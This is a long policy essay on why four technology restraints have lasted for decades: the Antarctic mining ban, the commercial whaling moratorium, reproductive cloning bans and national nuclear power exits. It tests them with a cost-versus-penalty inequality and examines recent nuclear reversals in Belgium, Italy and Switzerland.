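# What kept long-lived technology restraints in force across decades

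## Four restraints and how long they have held

A technology restraint is a decision by states, or by a profession, not to build, use or exploit something that at least some actors are able and willing to pursue. Four well-known examples are the ban on mining in Antarctica, the moratorium on commercial whaling, the laws against cloning a human child, and the choice of several countries to do without nuclear power. The oldest dates from 1978. Most still stood in October 2026, although some of the nuclear exits had been reversed or were close to being reversed. People who argue for limits on artificial intelligence sometimes cite such cases as precedents, so it matters what kept them in force.

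### Mining in Antarctica

Twelve states adopted the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 to reserve the area south of 60 degrees South for peaceful use, leaving rival territorial claims there unsettled. The treaty had 58 parties in April 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). Only some of them, the Consultative Parties, can vote at the yearly meetings that govern the continent. Twenty-nine Consultative Parties attended the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, according to the ministry's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026).

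For most of the 1980s these states were preparing to regulate mining. In June 1988 they met in Wellington and adopted a minerals convention, on the assumption that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign it, and that August he and the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, jointly proposed a complete ban. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, negotiating the replacement took four sessions and just under a year. The parties adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991 as the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol.

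The ban is Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991, copy from the Marine Mammal Commission), which reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The Protocol allows no reservations, so a state cannot join and exempt itself from Article 7.

The Protocol could take effect only after every state that had voting rights in 1991 had ratified it. Verdragenbank's *Protocol on environmental protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Spain's ratification in July 1992 and the last, Japan's, on 15 December 1997. The Protocol entered into force thirty days later, on 14 January 1998. It binds all the Consultative Parties, because a newcomer must ratify it before getting a vote. It also binds any other treaty members that have joined it, but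 not states outside the treaty.

According to the Australian Antarctic Program, the ban on Antarctic mining has no expiry date, although many people believe it lasts 50 years. From 2048, a Consultative Party can ask for a conference to review the Protocol. No commercial mine or oil well has ever operated on the continent.

### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission, which had 89 member governments in 2026, regulates whaling under a 1946 convention. A binding annex to the convention, the Schedule, sets whaling seasons, minimum sizes and catch limits. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to add the moratorium to the Schedule as paragraph 10(e). The paragraph sets the commercial catch limit for every stock at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the open ocean and the 1986 season on the coasts.

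On paper, the whaling moratorium was a pause. *The Schedule* of the International Whaling Commission still carries the older rule that members may hunt commercially from stocks in good condition, up to 90 per cent of the sustainable yield. Paragraph 10(e), a few lines below, begins "Notwithstanding" and overrides that rule. The members kept the quota system and set the quotas to zero instead of outlawing whaling as such. In the same paragraph, they undertook to assess the effects by 1990 at the latest and to consider other quotas.

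The zero catch limit applies only to killing "for commercial purposes". Indigenous communities in Greenland, Russia, the United States and St. Vincent and the Grenadines may hunt for subsistence, and the convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research, according to *International Whaling Commission*, a page by the US agency NOAA Fisheries. The limit also does not bind every member. A government that objects to a change in the Schedule within the prescribed period is not bound by it, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to this one. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, so the limit does not bind them, according to the notes in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule*. Iceland hunts under a reservation, and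 Japan left the convention in 2019.

The latest challenge to the moratorium came at the commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors had proposed a draft resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that offered a path back to commercial hunting. Grenada withdrew the draft on the last day (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*), and the moratorium remained in force, forty years after it took effect.

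### Cloning a human child

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had removed the nucleus from an egg, replaced it with the nucleus of a body cell from another sheep, and implanted the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. The basic steps are not specific to sheep, and within months legislators in several countries were drafting bans on using them to produce a person, which is called reproductive cloning. Research cloning uses the same first steps to create embryos for study or cell therapy but does not implant them.

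No worldwide treaty followed, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened a protocol for signature in January 1998 that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It came into force in March 2001 and binds the states that ratified it, which do not include Britain or Germany. Britain passed its own act in 2001, and Germany's 1990 embryo protection law already covered cloning. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, though some states do.

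The exact offence therefore varies by country. The British offence was to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, which leaves licensed laboratories free to clone embryos for research. German law makes it a crime even to create a cloned embryo. All these laws prohibit producing a cloned child. A few groups have claimed such births, but nobody has produced verifiable evidence of one. Compliance is harder to confirm here than in the other cases because a healthy cloned child would look like any other child.

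### National exits from nuclear power

Each nuclear exit is a domestic decision that governs only one country's power companies. Other countries still run reactors. *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), a survey by GRS, Germany's technical organisation for reactor safety, counts 415 reactors in operation.

Austria, Denmark and Italy rejected nuclear power early. In November 1978, Austrians voted by about one percentage point against starting up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month and made the ban part of constitutional law in 1999. The Danish parliament removed nuclear power from national energy planning in 1985, when the country had not built any power reactors. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, Italian voters rejected the legal provisions that supported building nuclear plants, and the country's last reactors closed in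 1990.

Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan had larger reactor fleets. Germany legislated a phase-out in 2002, extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and reversed the extension in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. Its last three plants shut on 15 April 2023. Belgium banned new reactors by law in 2003 and set closing dates for the existing ones, but parliament lifted the ban on new construction in May 2025, according to GRS. Swiss law has forbidden new plants since 2018, but the four existing reactors, which supply 29.2 per cent of the country's electricity, may run for as long as the regulator judges them safe. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025.

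### Force and obedience

The four restraints are different kinds of rules. The Madrid Protocol is a treaty over a commons, an area where no state's rule is generally accepted. The moratorium is a number in a quota table. The cloning bans are an uneven set of criminal laws with gaps, and the nuclear exits are energy policy. These differences affect what counts as failure. A single clinic could breach a cloning ban, while a parliament that no longer wants its nuclear exit can change the law.

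Durability also has two parts: how long a restraint stays in force and how far people obey it. The table keeps them apart.

| Restraint | Counted from | Years to October 2026 | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic mining ban | Entry into force, January 1998 | 28 | In force, no expiry date | Obeyed |
| Whaling moratorium | 1985/86 season | 40 | In force | Eroded: some states still hunt commercially |
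| Reproductive cloning bans | Council of Europe protocol in force, March 2001 | 25 | In force where enacted, with gaps elsewhere | Obeyed, as far as anyone can tell |
| Austria, nuclear | Law of December 1978 | 47 | In force, constitutional since 1999 | Obeyed |
| Denmark, nuclear | Parliamentary decision, 1985 | 41 | Under review since 2025 | Obeyed |
| Italy, nuclear | Referendum, November 1987 | 38 | Government moving to reopen since 2025 | Obeyed: no power reactor since 1990 |
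| Germany, nuclear | Last closure, April 2023 | 3 | In force | Obeyed |
| Belgium, nuclear | Law of 2003 | 22, to May 2025 | Repealed | Eroded: two reactors to run until the end of 2035 |
| Switzerland, nuclear | Ban on new plants, 2018 | 8 | In force in early 2026, with repeal under discussion | Obeyed |
| Taiwan, nuclear | Last closure, 2025 | 1 | Exit completed, contested since | Obeyed at completion |

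The figures in the years column are hard to compare because their starting points differ. Germany's exit would be 24 years old instead of 3 if it were counted from the country's first phase-out law. Austria has gone 47 years without nuclear power, but it gave up a plant that had never sold any electricity, which is a smaller sacrifice than closing a fleet.

The whaling moratorium is the clearest case of a restraint that remains in law but has not fully stopped the practice. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, or over a thousand a year, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by EIA UK, which campaigns to end the hunt. The total includes whales taken under research permits. The briefing attributes the hunting to provisions of the whaling convention and to Japan's later status as a non-member, so these states arguably did not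 break the moratorium. The table still lists it as eroded because commercial whaling has continued despite a commercial quota of zero.

States complied with the Antarctic mining ban before it was in force. It took effect more than six years after October 1991, and no state started mining in the meantime. In Belgium, the nuclear phase-out continued after the legal ban ended. Parliament lifted the ban on new reactors in 2025, and three old reactors shut down that year. The government was soon talking to the operator about whether closed reactors might run again.

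### What began a ban and what kept it

A second distinction is between founding causes, which brought a restraint about, and sustaining causes, which kept it in force afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because the founding story is usually more dramatic and people keep retelling it. An accident or a speech may have produced a ban without being the reason it was still in force in its thirtieth year. A cause is sustaining only if the restraint would have weakened or fallen had that cause disappeared in, say, year fifteen.

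The whaling moratorium shows the gap clearly, because members of the International Whaling Commission have stated their reasons both for adopting it and for keeping it. *The 'moratorium'*, the commission's own history of the decision, includes two disagreements among the factors behind the 1982 vote. Members could not agree on catch limits, given the scientific uncertainty about the stocks, and they differed over whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could reduce the first problem. The commission's scientists spent over eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits from poor data, and the commission accepted it.

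The moratorium began partly because there was no safe way to set quotas. If scientific uncertainty had been sustaining it, it ought to have weakened once such a method existed, but it did not. The members had agreed that a scheme of inspection and observation must be in place before any hunting resumed, and they then argued for more than a decade about observers, DNA registers, costs and animal welfare. A Japanese proposal that would have lifted the moratorium lost by 23 votes to 29 in 2005, and by 2006 the working group had reported that its talks were at an impasse. The *Resolution on Responsibilities Related to Commercial Whaling Activities* (2024) restated the commission's support for the moratorium. It gave as grounds the full recovery of whale populations, the working of marine ecosystems and precaution against growing threats to whales, including climate change and ocean noise.

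The official reasons may not be the ones that kept the moratorium in place. Governments may also have kept it because voters like whales or because few people wanted the meat.

### An inequality for sorting the explanations

There are many candidate sustaining causes, and it helps to have somewhere to put each of them. The following inequality is an organising device and has no standing as a finding. An actor who is able to break a restraint complies as long as

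V − S < pF + R + K

Here V is the value of the forbidden activity to that actor and S is the value of the best substitute, so the left side is the forgone value, which is what the actor gives up by complying. On the right, p is the chance of detection, F is the formal penalty, R is the loss of reputation, and K is the cost of starting again, which grows as plants, fleets and skills decay. All the amounts must be in the same unit and cover the same period.

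As an invented example, suppose a power company would gain 100 million euros over the life of a forbidden plant and 70 million from the best alternative, so its forgone value is 30 million. The chance of detection is one half and the fine is 20 million, which makes the expected fine 10 million. Damage to its reputation adds 15 million and rebuilding its capacity adds 25 million. The total is 50 million, more than the 30 million it forgoes, so the company complies.

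If the alternative loses half its value, S falls from 70 to 35, the forgone value rises to 65, and the company would rather build. Even perfect inspection would not stop it, because with p at 1 the right side is only 60. With the original numbers, the restraint also fails if the company never dismantled its old plant. K is then zero and the right side drops to 25, which is less than the forgone value of 30, although neither the fine nor the market has changed.

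The inequality is crude in at least three ways. First, it does not multiply R by p. That is right for a reactor or a whaling fleet, which nobody can hide, but wrong for a secret clinic, which loses its reputation only if someone finds out. Second, it has no separate term for moral taboo, which belongs in R if other people would shun the offender and lowers V, possibly below zero, if the actor itself thinks the act wrong. Third, actors differ, and a restraint that satisfies the inequality for ninety-nine companies can still fail because of the hundredth, so V and the other figures should be those of the keenest capable actor.

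The inequality also covers only restraints that end because somebody stops complying. The other way a restraint can end is collective repeal. When the parties lift a ban together, F and most of R disappear for everyone, and K becomes the main obstacle. In the invented example, the company's 30 would then exceed the remaining 25, so it would build under the same conditions in which it used to comply. How easily the parties can repeal a restraint depends on the reversal rule, the vote or procedure needed to lift it. Antarctica currently requires unanimity among the Consultative Parties, the whaling commission requires three quarters of the votes cast, and most of the countries that gave up nuclear power require an ordinary majority in parliament. Belgium's restraint ended by repeal. Its parliament lifted the ban imposed by the 2003 law, and no company had built a reactor in defiance of it.

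## Low forgone value and cheap substitutes

The simplest explanation for a lasting ban is that nobody loses much by it. When the forgone value V − S in the inequality is close to zero, a small fine or a little embarrassment is enough to make people comply, and there is little need to invoke moral taboo or inspection to explain why they do. This fits Antarctica and whaling fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the forgone value is low, and in some cases the restraint itself helped to lower it.

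### Antarctic minerals and oil

Geologists have found traces of many minerals in Antarctica, but no deposit that would be profitable to mine. The US Geological Survey's *Mineral resources of Antarctica* (1974) estimates a 7.5 per cent chance of finding a base-metal deposit, such as copper or lead, in the most promising region, the mountain belt that continues the Andes. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1989), in *Potential Mineral Resources in Antarctica*, found only two minerals in large enough amounts to be called deposits, iron ore and coal. A later USGS paper with the same title as the 1974 one describes iron-bearing rock at least 400 metres thick and at least 120 kilometres long, mostly under ice. But iron and coal are plentiful in places with ports and railways. The Office estimated that Antarctic ore would need to hold $200 to $400 worth of metal per ton to be worth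 mining. For gold, that meant about ten times the grade that companies were then developing in the western United States.

In *Development of an Antarctic Oil Field* (1989), the Office modeled the finances of a hypothetical oil field of 4 billion barrels under the Ross Sea, with six floating platforms and a fleet of icebreaking tankers. The field would be profitable if oil rose to about double its 1988 price. Fields of one billion and 250 million barrels would need three to eight times the 1988 price. The Office called its assumptions optimistic, and it left out most of the cost of surveying before a discovery.

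It also predicted no Antarctic oil for at least thirty years. At the model's discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a dollar earned thirty years from now is worth 1/1.1³⁰ dollars today, or less than six cents. Even a profitable field therefore had little present value in 1989, which must have made it easier for governments to drop the minerals convention they had just negotiated. This reason for restraint gets weaker every year, because the thirty years are now over.

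Later price estimates are higher but no more certain. William Muntean's article for the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, repeats an unnamed geologist's 2018 estimate that Antarctic oil would need a price above $200 a barrel. Crude sold for about $15 in 1988, so the Office's threshold of double that price comes to a little over $60 in 2018 money. The estimates differ by a factor of three because so little is known about the costs, but both are above the breakeven prices of competing sources. Rystad Energy's *Shale project economics still reign supreme* puts the average breakeven price of new oil at $27 a barrel onshore in the Middle East, $43 in deep water, $45 for North American shale and $57 for Canadian-style oil sands.

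In a discussion published by the National Academies, Geoffrey Larminie suggested that a single exploration well on an island beside Antarctica might cost about $300 million, compared with about $20 million in the northern North Sea, where logistics already made up most of the cost. Transport and supply account for much of the difference.

Kingston (1991), in *The undiscovered oil and gas of Antarctica*, estimated that Antarctica has about 19 billion barrels of recoverable oil, with only 6 billion in fields large enough to develop, according to S&P Global's *Russia stokes political tensions with hunt for Antarctic oil* (2020). The world burns 6 billion barrels in about two months. A much larger figure in circulation, 513 billion barrels, comes from Rosgeologia, Russia's state survey company, but it covers "potential" oil and gas, and nobody has shown how much of that a company could recover.

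Warming may raise the value of Antarctic minerals, but slowly. Lucas, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Antarctic mineral resources in a warming world*, modelled how much land the retreating ice will uncover. In their high-melt scenario, ice-free land grows by about 1,350 square kilometres by 2100 and 120,000 by 2300. Based on the copper in comparable Andean rock, they estimate that the land newly exposed on the Antarctic Peninsula by 2300 could hold 12 to 25 million tonnes of copper, roughly what the world's mines now produce in six months to a year.

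### Whale oil and whale meat

Whale products had substitutes long before the moratorium. In the nineteenth century people burned whale oil in lamps, but petroleum-based kerosene replaced it from the 1860s. In the early twentieth century, chemists learned to harden liquid oils with hydrogen, and manufacturers began turning whale oil into margarine and soap. Palm, soya and other vegetable oils eventually replaced it in those products too, while mineral and synthetic lubricants replaced sperm whale oil in machinery.

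Replacing whale oil with kerosene in lamps was not enough to save the whales, because people found another use for the oil. The killing peaked a century later, in the 1960s, when whalers took more than 700,000 animals, according to EIA UK. Cheap vegetable oil and a shortage of whales together shrank the industry. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway had all given up Antarctic whaling by the end of the 1960s, well over a decade before the 1982 vote, so the moratorium cost them little.

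Japan hunted whales mainly for meat, and its market collapsed later. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat in 1962, or about two kilograms each. In recent years they have eaten a few thousand tonnes a year, or some tens of grams each. The drop alone does not prove that people lost interest, since shrinking quotas and then the moratorium removed most of the meat from the market.

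Unsold meat is better evidence of weak demand. Before the 2024 season, Japan had more than 4,300 tonnes of whale meat in freezers, according to EIA UK. At least 2,000 tonnes of it came from the 2,546 tonnes Iceland had shipped the year before, so nearly four fifths of that shipment was still unsold. The state nonetheless lent the whaling company money for a new factory ship, and the repayments come to at least $2.4 million a year for twenty years. That is about $11,000 per whale, before fuel and crew, based on the factory fleet's 2023 catch of 211 whales.

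Norway offers a clearer test of whether the whaling moratorium is holding back a valuable industry, because its objection to the moratorium leaves it free to hunt. If the industry were valuable, Norwegian whalers should fill the quotas their government sets, but they killed only 429 of a permitted 1,278 whales in 2019 and 507 of 1,000 in 2023. EIA UK reports that public support has in some years amounted to half the value of the landed meat or more, and in a 2022 poll only 2 per cent of Norwegians said they ate whale often. However, a separate international ban on trade in whale products closes most export markets, so part of the weak demand results from another restraint.

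Iceland's whalers had a permit for 2024 but did not use it. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Iceland cancelled its 2024 and 2025 hunts partly because economic trouble had cut demand and whaling did not look profitable enough, although a ship went out again in June 2026. Another obstacle was that the 2024 permit arrived late and covered only one season, after a dispute over animal welfare.

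Japan is the hard case for this explanation. It left the whaling convention in 2019 to hunt commercially, even though its consumers buy little whale meat. A purely commercial estimate of V would have predicted that Japan would give up commercial whaling. The explanation can be made to fit by adding national pride, fishing politics or food security to V, and these may well be what moved the government. But if V can include anything, "the forgone value was low" can be said of any country that complied. A useful test requires measuring V beforehand, in money, and that measure gives the wrong prediction for Japan.

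### Who would still want a clone

No clinic offers reproductive cloning, so there are no prices or waiting lists to measure demand by. A rough estimate is still possible, because most people who might want a clone in order to have a child have an alternative. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, helps many couples who have usable eggs and sperm. If one partner has none, a donor can supply them. The child is then genetically related to only one partner, as a cloned child would be.

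Cloning offers something unique mainly to couples in which neither partner has usable eggs or sperm. Roughly one man in a hundred has no sperm in his semen, and by the usual estimate about one woman in a hundred loses ovarian function before forty. If the two conditions occur independently, both affect about one couple in 10,000. In a country the size of Britain, where perhaps 300,000 couples a year try for a first child, that is about 30 couples a year. In another 6,000 or so, one partner would be affected. If one in a hundred of these couples would rather clone that partner than use a donor, which is a guess, the total rises to about 90 couples a year. If one in ten would, it rises to about 630. By comparison, some 50,000 patients a year have IVF in Britain.

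The estimate leaves out single people and same-sex couples, most of whom can also use donors, though some would prefer not to involve a donor's genes. More importantly, it leaves out people for whom IVF is no substitute for cloning. Parents who have lost a child, for example, might pay to have that child cloned, even though cloning could not bring the child back. Customers already pay an American company about $50,000 to clone a dog.

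For most infertile couples, then, V − S is small or negative, even before accounting for how often cloning fails. For a few people it could be very large, and a clinic needs only one such customer to break a ban. Cheap substitutes explain why no fertility industry lobbies to lift the cloning laws, but not why, as far as anyone can tell, no determined customer has yet had a cloned child.

### CFCs and a substitute that came late

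Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts. People often cite the protocol as the restraint that worked because a substitute was available.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had scaled back its search for replacements around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, as negotiations sped up, and said it could sell alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In 1987, before those alternatives were on sale, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They agreed to a complete phase-out only in 1990, once replacements were clearly coming, and two years later they brought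 the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

In the inequality, S rose because of the restraint. Nobody would pay more for a new refrigerant while the old one was legal and cheap, so the replacement had no buyers until governments promised to phase the old one out. The companies that lost CFC sales were also well placed to sell the replacements, which further reduced their loss. Where no replacement existed, governments kept permitting CFCs, as they did in asthma inhalers until manufacturers had redesigned the inhalers.

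Low forgone value did matter here, but in 1987 it was partly a forecast. The restraints on whaling and Antarctic mining did not depend on such a forecast, because vegetable oils were already on sale and cheaper oil fields were already in production.

### Large value that nobody can collect

AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of artificial intelligence, has looked for the opposite kind of case, in which actors held back from a highly valuable technology. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger and puts the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars.

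The largest case is geoengineering, here meaning the spraying of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits for $1 billion to $10 billion a year in costs. Another case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from not using them early against Covid-19 at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. For nuclear power, it estimates a loss of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus thousands of lives, while Korzekwa writes of tens of billions of dollars in some countries. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, people sometimes forgo very large gains.

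Korzekwa himself gives the main reason for doubt, which is that it is unclear who could have collected the money. The temptation may therefore have been nearer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. V in the inequality is the value to a particular actor, and a benefit spread over a billion people is small for each of them and may be nothing to the company that would have to do the work. If Pfizer had finished its vaccine two months earlier, it would have saved many lives but might have sold about the same number of doses. A utility that replaces a coal plant with a reactor prevents lung disease in people who will never pay it for that. Officials who could approve such projects gain even less because, as Korzekwa points out, regulators take the blame when something they allowed goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well.

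This argument explains some cases better than others. On the least favourable figures for geoengineering, a benefit of $1 trillion and a cost of $10 billion, a country comes out ahead if its share of the benefit is more than 1 per cent. Several countries are surely large enough for that, and none has started. Something other than an inability to capture the benefit must be holding them back, whether scientists' disapproval, uncertainty about side effects or the fact that the benefits are a forecast for the middle of the century. Nuclear power also offers savings that a country could capture. Korzekwa notes that switching to it from coal could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. Some countries kept to their nuclear exits even when energy became expensive, which is hard to explain by low value.

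Antarctica is a pure case of the collection problem. The Antarctic Treaty leaves sovereignty unsettled and lets any party with inspection rights visit sites without notice, so, as CSIS explains, a company that struck oil could not expect to keep rivals off the find or keep its operations secret. The treaty states made the minerals less valuable to anyone who might want them by refusing to create property rights. The minerals convention they abandoned would have issued permits for defined blocks, and the Office of Technology Assessment made secure rights a condition of its oil scenario.

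### Whether the bans hid the value

The most serious objection is that the forgone value may seem low only because the ban stopped people from looking for it. Nobody drills exploration wells where production is illegal, and an unused technology does not improve.

In Antarctica, however, the pessimistic assessments came before the states adopted the ban in October 1991. The Geological Survey's poor odds date from 1974 and the Office's oil model from 1989. *Are there petroleum resources in Antarctica* (1984) concluded that only supergiant fields might pay, and *Petroleum geology of western Antarctica* (1990) judged production largely beyond existing technology and probably uneconomic. The Australian Antarctic Program also holds that economics had prevented commercial mining before the Protocol took effect. But early pessimism can also reflect a lack of knowledge. Ice covers about 98 per cent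 of the continent, and when the Geological Survey described the iron deposits, hardly anyone had prospected even the bare rock.

The ban also did not stop all searching for oil and gas. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024) traced Rosgeologia to the Weddell Sea six times from 2011 onwards. In early 2020 the company surveyed 4,400 kilometres of seabed elsewhere off the continent and said openly that it wanted to assess the oil and gas. It could do so because the ban exempts scientific research. Seismic surveys are cheap, but they only show where oil might be. Confirming that it is there requires exploratory drilling, which would plainly breach the Protocol, according to S&P Global.

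Bidders' response when a government lifts a similar restraint can help show whether a closed-off resource is worthless or merely hidden. The United States offered oil leases in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in January 2021, after decades of keeping drillers out. No major oil company bid, and the sale raised less than 1 per cent of the revenue Congress had counted on, according to WWF's *Economics of Oil Development in Arctic Refuge*. WWF campaigns against drilling there. Bidders also had political reasons to stay away, because a president who opposed drilling in the refuge took office two weeks later. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a closed area contains valuable resources.

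If low value alone protected Antarctica, pressure on the ban should grow when oil prices are high. Oil neared $150 a barrel in 2008 and cost around $100 or more for most of 2011 to 2014, well above the Office's threshold for a supergiant field even after adjusting for inflation, but no state moved to reopen the question. Rosgeologia announced its survey in 2020, when oil was about $60. This suggests either that companies thought the real threshold was far higher, as the $200 estimate implies, or that something besides price was keeping the ban in place. A deep research well in the Ross Sea would distinguish between these explanations much better than another survey. If it found a supergiant field and governments still kept the ban, low value could no longer explain their restraint.

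The objection is stronger for technologies that get cheaper with practice. Korzekwa reports that until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a steady fraction. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants, which slowed learning and helped keep nuclear power expensive. Restraint sustains itself more directly in geoengineering, where opponents say nobody has shown the technology to be safe and also oppose the experiments that could show it. In both cases, the technology's low value today is partly a result of earlier restraint, so it cannot count as an independent cause of that restraint.

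Antarctic oil differs from both because companies can learn to drill among icebergs in the Arctic without violating the Antarctic ban, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to do so. A ban that covers only one place lets the technology improve elsewhere, so the value forgone under the ban can rise even if everyone complies with it.

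## Nuclear exits when energy became dear

If bans last because people lose little from them, they should weaken when people start to lose more. The nuclear exits tested this between 2022 and 2026, when power from imported gas, the usual alternative to nuclear electricity, twice became much more expensive. The first rise followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the second came in early 2026, when a war in Iran and a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz held up fuel from the Gulf. The bans had not changed, but S in the inequality fell, so the forgone value V − S rose.

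Europe's benchmark gas price was around 20 euros per megawatt-hour for most of the 2010s, passed 300 euros in August 2022, and was back to about 35 by May 2025. When gas is expensive, the owner of a running reactor can immediately sell electricity at the higher price. A company that wins permission to build a reactor today will have no electricity to sell from it for ten or twenty years, and this year's gas price is a poor guide to prices then. On financial grounds alone, expensive gas should keep old reactors open but do much less to end bans on new ones.

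### Belgium

Belgium's phase-out law of January 2003 came out of a coalition deal with the Greens and limited each of its seven reactors to forty years. Parliament amended the law in 2013 and 2015 so that two of the oldest reactors could run for another ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). The two youngest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, were due to close in 2025, but in March 2022, three weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government decided to keep them running until 2035. Under the final agreement with their owner, the French company Engie, the state took a half share in both reactors and became responsible for the nuclear waste, for which Engie pays it 15 billion euros.

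The two reactors have a combined capacity of 2,184 megawatts and produce about 17 million megawatt-hours a year if they run 90 per cent of the time. Belgian wholesale electricity cost roughly 200 euros per megawatt-hour more in 2022 than in 2019, so a year's output was worth about 3.4 billion euros more at 2022 prices. Yet the same government let Doel 3 close in September 2022, a month after the gas price peaked, and Tihange 2 four months later. Each was about as large as either of the reactors the government was saving, though Engie had spent years preparing to shut Doel 3 and Tihange 2.

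On 15 May 2025 Belgium's Chamber of Representatives repealed the phase-out law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Gas then cost about a tenth of its peak price. The bigger change was in parliament, where a new coalition had taken office at the start of February 2025 after voters moved from the Greens to pro-nuclear parties in the 2024 election. S&P Global's *Belgian parliament approves new nuclear capacity, life extensions* (2025) attributes the voters' shift partly to the war in Ukraine and partly to a fear that reliance on renewables was making electricity expensive. If that is right, the high gas price of 2022 did contribute to the repeal, but only three years later and through an election.

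Engie still wanted to leave the business after the repeal. Its chief executive had called running the two reactors beyond 2035 "unthinkable". On 30 April 2026 the government signed a letter of intent to buy all seven reactors, five of them already shut, along with their staff and liabilities. Turki (2026) reported in *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants* that the blockade had pushed Belgian energy inflation to 10.6 per cent that month. The two sides missed their deadlines of 1 October and 4 November, then set a new one of 12 December and said they still disagreed about the price.

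### Italy and the reactors next door

Italians have voted against nuclear power twice, in 1987 and in June 2011. The government had been planning to build new reactors before the second vote, but after the Fukushima accident 94 per cent of those voting rejected them. Oil cost more than $110 a barrel at the time, so expensive energy is not enough to end a ban.

Italy's parliament asked the government to consider nuclear power again in May 2023, and Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, with eight abstentions (World Nuclear News, *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power*, 2026). The Senate gave its final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51, with seven abstentions. The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but does not yet allow anyone to build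 a reactor.

Italian opinion had moved towards nuclear power by then. In a June 2021 poll, one third of Italians favoured reconsidering it. In June 2026, about 55 per cent supported "next-generation" plants, according to *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Part of the increase may come from the wording, because the two polls asked different questions and some people may accept a new kind of reactor but not an old one.

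Italy could keep its ban on reactors for so long partly because it went on importing nuclear electricity. It imports some 50 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about a sixth of its consumption, much of it from France and Switzerland. France makes 66.8 per cent of its electricity in reactors, and Slovenia, on Italy's eastern border, makes about a third, according to GRS.

These imports raise S in the inequality. Suppose, with invented prices, that Italian reactors could have supplied 80 terawatt-hours a year at 60 euros per megawatt-hour, and that electricity from gas costs 90. Without imports, the ban costs 30 euros on each of 80 million megawatt-hours, or 2.4 billion euros a year. If 50 of the 80 terawatt-hours come from abroad at 65 euros, the loss on that part is 5 euros per megawatt-hour, or 250 million euros. Gas supplies the other 30 terawatt-hours at a loss of 900 million, so the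 ban costs 1.15 billion in total, less than half of what it would cost without imports.

Italy saves less by importing French power when all of Europe is short of electricity, because French sellers charge the market price rather than their production cost. French supply can also fall short, as it did in 2022. About half of France's reactors were offline at times that year, many for corrosion checks and repairs, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in more than forty years. Italy's substitute for its own nuclear power therefore became scarcer in the same months that its gas became expensive.

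Austria and Denmark are in a similar position, with Czech and Swedish reactors across the border. A country that closes its own reactors but buys power from its neighbours' reactors has only partly given up nuclear power, and it can do this only as long as the neighbours keep theirs running.

### Switzerland, Denmark and Sweden

The Swiss also import electricity, but supporters of nuclear power there treat the imports as a danger. Switzerland imported about 6.8 terawatt-hours in the winter of 2025–26, roughly a fifth of its winter consumption, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). When the government proposed in 2024 to lift the ban on new plants, its main worries were the war in Ukraine, the age of the four remaining reactors, and the additional power that electric cars and heating will need if the country is to become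 climate-neutral by 2050, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants*.

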